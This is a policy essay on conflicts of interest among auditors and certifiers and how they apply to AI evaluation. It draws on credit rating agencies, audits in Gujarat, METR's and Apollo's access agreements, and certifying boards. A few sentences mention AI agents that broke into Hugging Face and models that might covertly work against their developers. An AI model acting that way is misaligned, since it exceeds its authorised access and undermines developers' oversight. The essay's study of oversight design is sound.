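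The temptation grew when banks began packaging thousands of mortgages into securities. A few banks created most of these, so each could take a lot of business to another agency. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous. In a 2004 email that Senate investigators published, an S&P employee complained of losing a huge deal to Moody's because S&P had demanded a much bigger cushion against losses. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so a top rating was valuable to the bank even if buyers doubted it. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

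Payment by issuers doesn't explain all of this. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could also have made. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that help separate the causes. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged mortgage-type securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

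Reforms have mostly not changed who chooses the credit rating agency. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge banks upfront, so an agency lost less money if it gave an unwelcome opinion. In 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities, but the final law replaced the board with a study. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists sees the same danger in AI audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators instead of letting developers pay them directly.

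### How large a penalty would deter a false pass

Suppose an audit firm expects $10 million of future work from a developer, and an adverse finding adds 30 percentage points to the risk of losing it. The finding costs the firm $3 million on average. A firm that cares only about money will pass a faulty system unless the expected penalty exceeds $3 million. If the overseer detects 5% of false passes, the penalty must be more than $60 million, because 5% of $60 million is $3 million. If it detects 25%, the penalty must be more than $12 million.

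The overseer can also reduce the auditor's risk of losing work for reporting honestly. If the developer had less say over who gets the next audit, an adverse finding might raise that risk by only three percentage points.

| Chance that the overseer detects a false pass | Penalty needed if an adverse finding costs $3 million | Penalty needed if it costs $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60 million | $6 million |
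| 25% | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| 80% | $3.75 million | $375,000 |

A $60 million penalty would do little to deter a firm with assets of $8 million, which would go bankrupt. To deter that firm with fines alone, the overseer would have to detect more than 37.5% of false passes. It could do this for a small certifier by back-checking every certificate. If the back-checkers recognise 80% of the unsound ones, the firm can afford the penalty needed to deter it. Losing its licence would also cost the firm money, but no more than its other business is worth.

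Heavy penalties also hurt honest certifiers, who make mistakes too. If 5% of an honest firm's certificates are unsound, a penalty just large enough to offset the $3 million temptation costs the firm an average of $150,000 per certificate, whatever the detection rate. The firm will add this to its price or leave the market. The overseer could keep the largest penalties for certifiers that hid or ignored evidence, but that is harder to prove, so certifiers would be less likely to have to pay them.

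Many auditors would refuse to sign a false report at any price, and a dishonest one may underestimate the chance of getting caught. Still, deterring an audit firm from dishonesty is expensive while its client controls its income, and removing that control is usually cheaper.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for assigning certifiers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits. In the part of the scheme that Duflo and colleagues studied, private auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator.

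This system's rules included sensible safeguards: an audit firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees ($200–300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

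In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for 233 of 473 plants, which they chose at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
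- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old rules. For airborne particles, their auditors reported that 93% met the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75–100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors who want to protect a client without attracting attention would report figures like these. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

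Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. Stricter qualification requirements would probably not have fixed the old system, since these firms could report accurately when they had an incentive to.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants seem to have improved most, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which would explain this pattern. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped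 the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers had no randomised comparison for it. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors get more work. And a fee below the cost of the measurements would encourage auditors to skip them.

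### Assigning certifiers for AI

The Gujarat scheme would be fairly easy to copy for hospital ranking systems. Developers would pay a set fee into a fund, and an official would pick a qualified certifier at random. The overseer would recheck some of the results by contacting patients after they went home. The fee would have to cover that follow-up, or certifiers would skip it.

Frontier models are harder because nobody can measure hidden misalignment the way a laboratory measures water pollution. The overseer could plant faults and base accuracy pay on whether certifiers find them, but this would reward certifiers only for finding the kinds of fault the overseer knows how to plant. Assigning certifiers to developers is still useful when only two or three are qualified, because a developer that can't choose its certifier can't reward a lenient one with more audits. The developer could offer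 consulting contracts or jobs instead, so the fund's rules would have to ban those for some years.

Several people want developers to pay into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, should start one. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A fund would stop evaluators depending on one client's payments. But if developers chose who examined them, evaluators would still compete to please them, which is why Duflo and colleagues did not expect central payment to work unless evaluators were also assigned. A fund run by the industry could also drop an evaluator that all its members disliked. A public body or an independent board should therefore hold the money and assign the work. California's expert panel suggested in November that state officials might do the assigning.

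### Government examiners

Government examiners lose no fees when they refuse an applicant, even if applicants fund the agency. Drug companies' fees cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on reviewing human drugs. But a company can't choose a more lenient reviewer, and it owes the fee whatever the agency decides.

The fees drug companies pay the FDA can still affect its reviews, because the agency accepted deadlines in return for them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data. Still, an AI certifier should avoid targets that examiners will miss whenever they ask for one more test.

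Officials also tend to fear wrongly approving a system more than wrongly refusing one. A legislature may summon an examiner who passed a system that killed people, but probably not one who refused a system that would have saved lives. This makes examiners too cautious, unless a minister wants the product on the market and makes them too lenient. Examiners who hope to double their salary by working for an applicant also have a reason not to offend it.

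Government examiners are not guaranteed access either. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test unreleased models largely by agreement with developers. Without a legal right to access the models, a public examiner has to stay on good terms with the company, just as a private one does.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

METR takes no fees from the companies it examines. According to METR, donations pay for most of its work, and it refuses them from employees of the leading AI developers. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, has accepted money from current and former non-executive employees of such companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its founder, Miles Brundage, sees them as people who know the companies' problems and want more accountability. They may be, but employees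 often own shares in their employer, so METR's rule is safer.

METR does accept free use of developers' models. TNW reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore covered a large cost of an investigation into its own agents. A large donor could replace the credits but couldn't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. METR loses that access if a developer stops cooperating.

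Evaluators admit that their dependence on AI companies affects them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

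METR's report on AI agents used inside four companies in early 2026 is unusually frank about the effects. Each company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. METR challenged redactions only when they seemed important. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right of approval over the report.

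METR later criticized Anthropic's methods in its October review, which shows that it will publish unwelcome conclusions. The pressure seems to affect smaller choices, such as which details to include and how hard to argue over a redaction. These choices can still matter, since a government choosing between two suppliers would want the comparison that METR avoided.

Evaluators also have little power to refuse bad terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates can change this.

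Until such mandates exist, evaluators can at least publish the terms they accepted. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, which METR helped develop, according to its *Careers* page. The standard includes questions about the conditions of the evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Outsiders know that SecureBio got four days with OpenAI's model because SecureBio disclosed it under AEF-1. METR has also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. Readers can use these disclosures to discount a finding, although it is hard to tell how much to discount for a close personal relationship. Disclosure also didn't give SecureBio more time with the model.

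More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a nonbinding letter in September 2026 that went further. They urged the leading companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest and take steps to reduce them. They also wanted each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. A company that admits only one group can threaten to replace it, and outsiders have no second account to compare. If a company admitted three groups and then excluded the harshest, outsiders would notice, and the other two groups could still report the problem.

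### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, so the company can't easily tidy up before a visit. The evaluator can learn which tests staff skipped and which warnings managers ignored. But working closely with the engineers may also make the evaluator less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors reported more honestly when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant.

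Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic will have access similar to an employee's, but another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to promote its AI to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict. An adverse finding could lose Accenture that business as well as the evaluation contract. A certifier in this position should have to give up the other business, because separating the two teams internally doesn't remove the parent company's interest in both.

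OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* examines in detail:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
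| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the promise. The evaluators cannot read staff messages on Slack, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

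Certifiers should copy the terms that let Apollo tell readers when OpenAI has withheld information. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

All four agreements begin with a short pilot. Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027. An evaluator that hopes for another engagement has a reason to be agreeable during the pilot. A certifier could give embedded staff a fixed term of perhaps a year, non-renewable at the same company, and require the company to explain publicly if it ends the placement early.

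### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed that governments create a market for regulation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how these "regulatory markets" would work. A government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must pay for oversight from a licensed regulator, and the government holds the regulators accountable for the results. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has argued for a similar scheme, which Fathom turned into model legislation for independent verification organizations.

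Supporters believe that competition will improve the checks. A private regulator with better tests could work faster or catch problems that others miss, and it could pay higher salaries than a government agency can. It could also change its methods within weeks when a new kind of model appears. Fathom expects a "race to the top" among these organisations. But attendees at its February 2026 workshop heard that the market had not yet formed at scale, because industry demand was weak and investors were reluctant to fund it.

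AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the private regulator. Suppose two licensed certifiers charge the same fee, but one catches 90% of faulty ranking systems and the other catches 50%. If both certificates have the same legal effect, a developer that doubts its system will choose the second certifier. A developer that believes its system is sound may do the same, because a less strict examination usually means fewer questions and a lower risk of a false alarm. The stricter certifier then has to relax its standards or close.

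Competition has made assessors more lenient in other markets. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as the rating agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that garages in New York State were more likely to pass cars in emissions tests when they had more local competitors. In both markets, the customer who chose the assessor wanted a favourable result, and the people whom a false result could harm had no say in the choice.

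Hadfield's scheme addresses this by having the government revoke the licence of a private regulator whose clients do not achieve the required outcomes. That can work for emergency departments, which produce enough cases to show within months that systems approved by one certifier miss more heart attacks than those approved by another. Revocation would come too late for a catastrophe that might happen once in 20 years, because every certifier will have a perfect record until then. For such risks, the government would have to plant faults and repeat examinations itself, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

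Competition among certifiers is more promising when someone who bears the risk chooses the certifier. Brundage told Fortune that insurers, investors or large companies that buy AI might demand audits. A group of hospitals could name the certifiers whose work it accepts and publish how many planted faults each one found. Certifiers would then gain business by finding more faults, though a hospital eager to cut staffing costs might not be very demanding either.

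### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer that assesses the risk also pays if the assessment is wrong. The idea dates back to the boiler associations, which inspected the boilers they insured.

An insurer might charge a developer $1 million a year to cover the ranking system. If claims average $600,000 a year for a sound system and $3 million for a faulty one, the insurer earns $400,000 on the sound system and loses $2 million on the faulty one. If one system in five is faulty, an insurer that accepts all of them loses an average of $80,000 a year per policy. It could raise every premium to $1.1 million instead of inspecting. But competition here rewards the insurer that judges risk best, because a rival that can recognise the sound systems could offer them a lower price and leave the first insurer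 with the faulty ones.

This works only if patients can make the developer pay. A family that never learns why a relative waited three hours will not sue, and a law that shields certified developers from liability would also shield their insurers. The insurer therefore has no reason to look for harms that never lead to a claim.

Insurers also need records of past losses to set a price, and they have few for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that many insurers are excluding AI from their policies, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's confidential reporting system, to supply the missing data. If a government required insurance before insurers were willing to sell it, it would in effect ban the AI product.

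The largest risks are the least suitable for insurance. Suppose a frontier model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and its insurance policy pays at most $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $5 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $50 million a year but the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer would not offer a large enough discount to make the developer install it.

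Insurers could also face claims on many policies at once if hundreds of hospitals used systems built on the same faulty model. Before 2008, the insurance group AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities with its own capital at stake. It misjudged how many of those securities would fail together, and the US government committed about $182 billion to rescue it.

CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses like the one the Price-Anderson Act provides for nuclear power. Under that act, private insurance pays first and the industry shares the losses above that, up to a limit. CSIS also wants governments to license independent verification organizations, so it does not expect insurers to do all the checking. A backstop would make insurers more willing to sell cover but give them less reason to worry about the worst outcomes. The government would then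 be insuring those outcomes, so it should charge developers for the cover and send its own examiners.

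## Detecting and limiting a board's drift toward its own interests

Institutional drift is a certifier's gradual shift from its public purpose toward its own income, scope, reputation or survival. It can happen even when examiners don't depend on any one applicant for fees, because they still have jobs, budgets and reputations to protect. For example, a board could refuse every gift from a developer but still make hospitals retest a sound ranking system every year because the fees pay its staff.

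Drift differs from capture in who benefits. A captured board passes a faulty system to please the developer, while a drifting board may refuse a sound one to protect itself. The developer's complaints can then make the drifting board look independent. Some safeguards against capture can make drift worse. If nobody connected with a developer may comment on the board's rules, the people most likely to notice a pointless requirement can't object to it.

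### Why organisations come to serve themselves

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why a handful of officials ran socialist parties that preached equality. A big party needs people who can manage its money, newspapers and negotiations. Ordinary members soon become unable to replace these officials, who come to depend on the party for a living. Michels thought Germany's Social Democrats had grown cautious because they would lose the organisation they had built if a revolution failed. Similarly, the director of a certifier with forty employees would find it hard to announce that ranking systems had become reliable enough not to need certificates.

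Michels overstated this drift when he called it an iron law. Lipset, Trow and Coleman, in *Union Democracy* (1956), described an American printers' union whose two parties regularly voted each other out of office. An organisation can also outlive its original aim and remain useful. The charity that funded the development of the polio vaccine turned to birth defects in 1958 instead of closing.

Officials can also cause drift without gaining anything from it. Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) that organisations train their officials to follow rules so reliably that following them becomes the aim. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen could not become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his required five years of residence,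 although the expedition was American. A certifier could similarly reject a ranking trial because the developer followed up patients for 45 days instead of the prescribed 30, even though the longer follow-up gives better evidence.

Strict rules protect applicants from favouritism, and officials' rigidity may not come from their training. Peter Blau, who observed two American agencies for *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), concluded that officials clung to rules mainly when they felt insecure. If he was right, a board that punishes every departure from procedure will make its examiners more rigid.

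In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that officials want larger budgets because money brings staff, salary and prestige, and that they can get them because the legislature doesn't know what the work costs. Suppose the first yearly inspection of certified systems is worth $99,000 to the public, each further one is worth $2,000 less than the last, and each costs $60,000. The legislature should buy 20 inspections, which are worth $1.6 million and cost $1.2 million. An agency that could present its budget as all or nothing might get 40, which would be worth $2.4 million and cost the same, so the public would gain nothing overall.

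Few agencies have that much bargaining power, and later research gave the theory mixed support. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, found that employees of American federal agencies gained little pay when their agency grew. Niskanen later decided that officials probably care most about the money left over after paying for the necessary work. If he is right, an outsider should look for comfortable offices and light workloads as well as unnecessary inspections.

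*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, explains why rules often shield established firms. A few firms each gain a lot from keeping newcomers out, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight about. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes. Opponents of AI regulation still cite the board. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, points out that it never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. But in 1978 Congress opened the market against the wishes of most large airlines and with the support of the board's own chairman, Alfred Kahn. The board closed at the start of 1985.

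An outcome that suits an industry doesn't prove that the industry arranged it. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter used a mathematical model to show that a regulator may favour established firms simply because it knows more about them. Carpenter and the historian David Moss complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They want a critic to give a defensible account of the public interest, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it.

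A critic who alleges drift should meet a similar standard. If a requirement brings in money, the critic should show that the board kept it after learning that it was useless, or dropped it only when the money stopped. Showing that it is useless isn't enough, because honest boards also adopt useless requirements.

### Wider scope, defensive refusals and old mistakes

Certifiers can drift toward their own interests by widening their scope, rejecting more systems to avoid blame, defending past decisions, excluding rivals, or requiring more renewals to raise income. Drift is hard to prove because there can also be good reasons for each of these actions.

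A board that certifies emergency-ranking systems might extend its certificates to software that schedules beds, and then to billing software. Scheduling errors can hurt patients, so the first extension may be sensible. But the board will want both, because each brings fees and staff. It should have to publish the harms each extension would prevent, and the legislature should decide whether to allow it.

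A board can also refuse a system defensively without being dishonest. Suppose it thinks the system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that certifying an unsafe system is four times as bad for patients as refusing a safe one. If refusing a safe system counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.4 from certifying and 0.9 from refusing, so the board should certify. But certifying an unsafe system might bring the board 20 times as much blame as refusing a safe one. On the same scale, the expected blame is 2 for certifying and 0.9 for refusing, so a board that wants to avoid blame will refuse.

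Once a board has certified a system, reports that the system missed heart attacks also call the board's own judgement into question. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. The successors had no reason to defend loans they hadn't made, though banks in trouble are also more likely to lose their managers. A certifier should therefore give complaints about a system to examiners who did not sign its certificate. If the whole body is attached to an old rule, as the Federal Circuit was with its patent tests, only an outside review will help.

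### Dentists and teeth whitening in North Carolina

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists, and the state's other dentists elected them. A dental hygienist and one consumer held the remaining seats. Around 2003, non-dentists began whitening teeth in salons and shopping malls for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers.

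From 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters telling teeth-whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. It also warned mall operators and got the state's cosmetology board to warn beauticians. After these warnings, the businesses closed. State law did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have asked a court to decide whether whitening counted as dentistry, or proposed a rule for state officials to review, but it did neither.

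The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an unlawful agreement among competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency and therefore immune from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three. A board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not work in the trade.

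Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that a state agency remains a state agency even if the state designed it badly, and asked how many practitioners must sit on a board before they control it. The dental board had warned that fewer professionals would serve on such agencies if they risked antitrust suits. The majority replied that states could supervise the boards or cover their members' legal costs. The concern about recruitment is reasonable for AI, because few people have the expertise to certify these systems, but a certifier can keep those people as advisers and give someone else the power to shut down a competitor.

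The dental board was an extreme case because the regulators and the regulated were the same people, so capture and drift were hard to tell apart. This arrangement is also common. Rebecca Haw Allensworth's *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) found that state laws give working members of the profession a majority on about 85% of American licensing boards.

### Recertification in internal medicine

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) is a private non-profit that certifies doctors who treat adults. A doctor can practise without its certificate, but many hospitals and insurers require one. Until 1990 the certificate lasted for life. After that, new certificates expired after ten years, and in 2014 the board added activities that doctors had to complete every two years and every five years.

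ABIM's direct fees look modest beside the value of the time doctors spend maintaining certification. Its 2024 fee schedule set them at $220 a year for a first certificate, $120 for each additional one, and $700 for doctors who chose the long examination over regular short quizzes. *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) estimated that the 2015 version would cost the average internist $23,607 over ten years, about nine-tenths of it in time. The board did not pay for that time, so it had little financial reason to reduce it.

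Drolet and Tandon (2017), in *Fees for Certification and Finances of Medical Specialty Boards*, found that the combined net assets of the main American medical boards grew from $237 million in 2003 to $635 million in 2013. This total doesn't show that the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) itself was rich.

The board exempted everyone who had certified before 1990 from recertification, so researchers could test whether recertification improves care by comparing doctors on either side of the cut-off. Two such studies appeared in the same journal in 2014. Hayes and colleagues studied 105 internists at four veterans' hospitals and found no significant difference on ten measures of care between those with lifetime certificates and those who had to renew. Gray and colleagues, some of whom worked for ABIM, found no effect on avoidable hospital admissions, but costs grew about 2.5% less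 among patients of doctors who had to renew.

In 2018 Gray and colleagues reported that doctors who had kept up their certification did better on five of six measures of routine care, such as regular tests for diabetic patients. Conscientious doctors may be more likely both to renew and to order the tests, so this comparison is weaker than the one based on the cut-off. Overall, the evidence supports a small benefit at most and doesn't establish how often doctors should renew.

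ABIM's main defence is that medical knowledge changes and doctors fall behind. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies in *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, and in about half of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome. This is a good reason for some kind of recheck, but it also makes the lifetime exemption hard to justify, since the exempt doctors were the oldest. Much as Stigler would have predicted, the exemption avoided a fight with established members and put the burden on newcomers.

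More than 19,000 people signed a petition against the 2014 changes. In February 2015 the board's president, Richard Baron, wrote that "ABIM clearly got it wrong" and suspended several requirements. The board later let doctors take short quizzes instead of the long examination. This retreat is evidence against the harshest view of the board's motives, but it was not prompted by the board's own review and came only after the petition and the founding of a rival board.

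Four internists sued the American Board of Internal Medicine in 2018, arguing that it used its control of initial certification to force doctors to buy a separate product, recertification. A federal court dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed in *Kenney v. American Board of Internal Medicine* (2021) that initial certification and recertification were a single product. The courts did not decide whether recertification was worth its cost. Antitrust law is therefore a poor tool against a board that asks too much of the people it has already certified.

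A hypothetical board that earns $10 million a year, $8 million of it from annual renewals, would have a financial incentive to keep them even if renewing every two years protected the public equally well. The change would cut its income by $4 million, or 40%. If each renewal costs the board 70% of the fee, doing fewer would save $2.8 million, leaving a shortfall of $1.2 million. But most of the savings would come from dismissing examiners, so managers would have to propose dismissing their colleagues.

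A fixed annual fee, however often the board re-examines a system, would remove much of this temptation. The board would then save money by dropping useless renewals, but it might drop useful ones too, so the overseer should set a minimum frequency. Better still, the board could randomly assign similar low-risk systems to renewal every year or every two years and compare the faults that appear in use. ABIM could have prevented much of the argument over its renewals by doing the same with its doctors in 1990.

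### What an outsider can measure

A journalist, a hospital association or a legislature's auditor can look for drift without access to the board's private discussions if the law requires the board to publish a few figures each year.

| Figure | What might indicate drift | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income from renewals | Renewals become more frequent after first-time applications fall | Systems have started to change faster |
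| Refusal rate | It jumps after a scandal and stays high | Developers are submitting worse systems |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | Many reversals, with no change in how the board decides | Only applicants with strong cases appeal |
| Decision times | Routine cases take longer although the board has more staff | Systems have become more complex |
| Members' later jobs | Members join consultancies that prepare applicants for the board's examination | Few other employers need their skills |

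A trend that follows a change in the board's circumstances is more informative than any single figure. If a board decides that systems need yearly checks in the same year that it runs short of money, it should have to show what else changed.

A board's refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which systems deserved to fail. An overseer could take ten refused applications and ten successful ones, remove the board's decisions, and send the applications to outside examiners. If the examiners would pass eight of the refused systems and all ten of the certified ones, the board is probably too cautious. If they would pass the same eight but refuse half of the certified ones, the board is more likely to be inaccurate, and lowering its standards would make things worse.

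A later job in industry is weaker evidence of leniency than people tend to think. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the American securities regulator and found that, on the whole, those who later joined firms defending clients against it had pursued cases more aggressively. Being tough may have shown future employers their skill. A board member who hopes to become a consultant may similarly want the certification examination to be long and complicated, so that applicants need help with it.

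### Remedies and how they fail

Adding outsiders is the most popular remedy, but it is one of the weakest when there are only one or two of them. The dental board's seven other members could always outvote its consumer member. Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), introduced in January to license independent verification organizations, would have set up an advisory council of up to 12 people with at least one citizen representative. A lone outsider also depends on the staff to explain what the board is doing. Several outsiders with a small budget to hire their own expert could do much more.

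The Virginia bill would also limit council members to two consecutive four-year terms and bar them from working for AI firms or verification organizations for a year afterwards. California's new rules bar auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to the television station KERO. Term limits address Michels's concern about leaders becoming indispensable, but they can shift power to permanent staff, who have no term limits. When American states adopted term limits for legislators, Carey, Niemi and Powell (1998) found in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* that governors, and possibly legislative staff, gained influence. A certifier should therefore rotate its senior staff between jobs as well as replace its board members.

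The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) writes the examination, decides how often doctors must renew and collects the fees. Having another body write the examination and set the renewal schedule would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But that body would have less contact with actual cases, so the certifier should have to send it every fault and every complaint about the rules. A standard-setter that sells its standards also has a financial reason to keep revising them.

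If only applicants can appeal, appeals will correct wrong refusals but rarely wrong approvals, since no developer appeals against its own certificate. A board that wants to avoid reversals will then become more lenient. Hospitals and patients' groups should also be able to appeal, with a limit on repeat appeals over the same evidence so that a competitor can't use them to block a rival's product.

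Slow decisions need a different remedy, because an applicant can't appeal a decision that the board has not made. One option is to let the product go on sale if the examiners miss a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses such a framework for frontier models and points out that the evaluation would then bind developers only when government testers had the capacity to finish it on time. A company could submit its model when the testers were busy. For a dangerous system, it would be safer to refund the fee and pass the case to another certifier.

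A legislature can also give a board an expiry date, so that someone must make the case for renewal. The 1978 law that set a closing date for the Civil Aeronautics Board helped to end it. Routine reviews have achieved less. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Practitioners turn up to defend their board, while the customers who would benefit from its closure mostly don't know about the hearing. An expiry date also invites a company to lobby for the end of a board that it finds too strict. The reviewer should therefore start from the board's error rates and the harms it has prevented, and should be able to recommend a narrower mandate instead of closure.

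Rival bodies give applicants an alternative. The National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, which doctors opposed to ABIM's programme founded in 2015, renews certificates more cheaply and without an examination. But it accepts only doctors already certified by a traditional board, so it relies on ABIM for the expensive initial certification. It probably made ABIM more responsive. Rivals issuing first certificates could also compete by being lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did. Competition would be safer if a second body handled renewals while the first kept the entry examination.

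Politicians can use several of these remedies to influence a board. The health secretary who replaced the whole vaccine committee said he was freeing it from industry. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, fears political control by Democrats. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicts that a federal AI department would refuse to approve models until their developers had dealt with "disinformation". That is speculation, but a board with a vague duty to prevent harm could be used for censorship.

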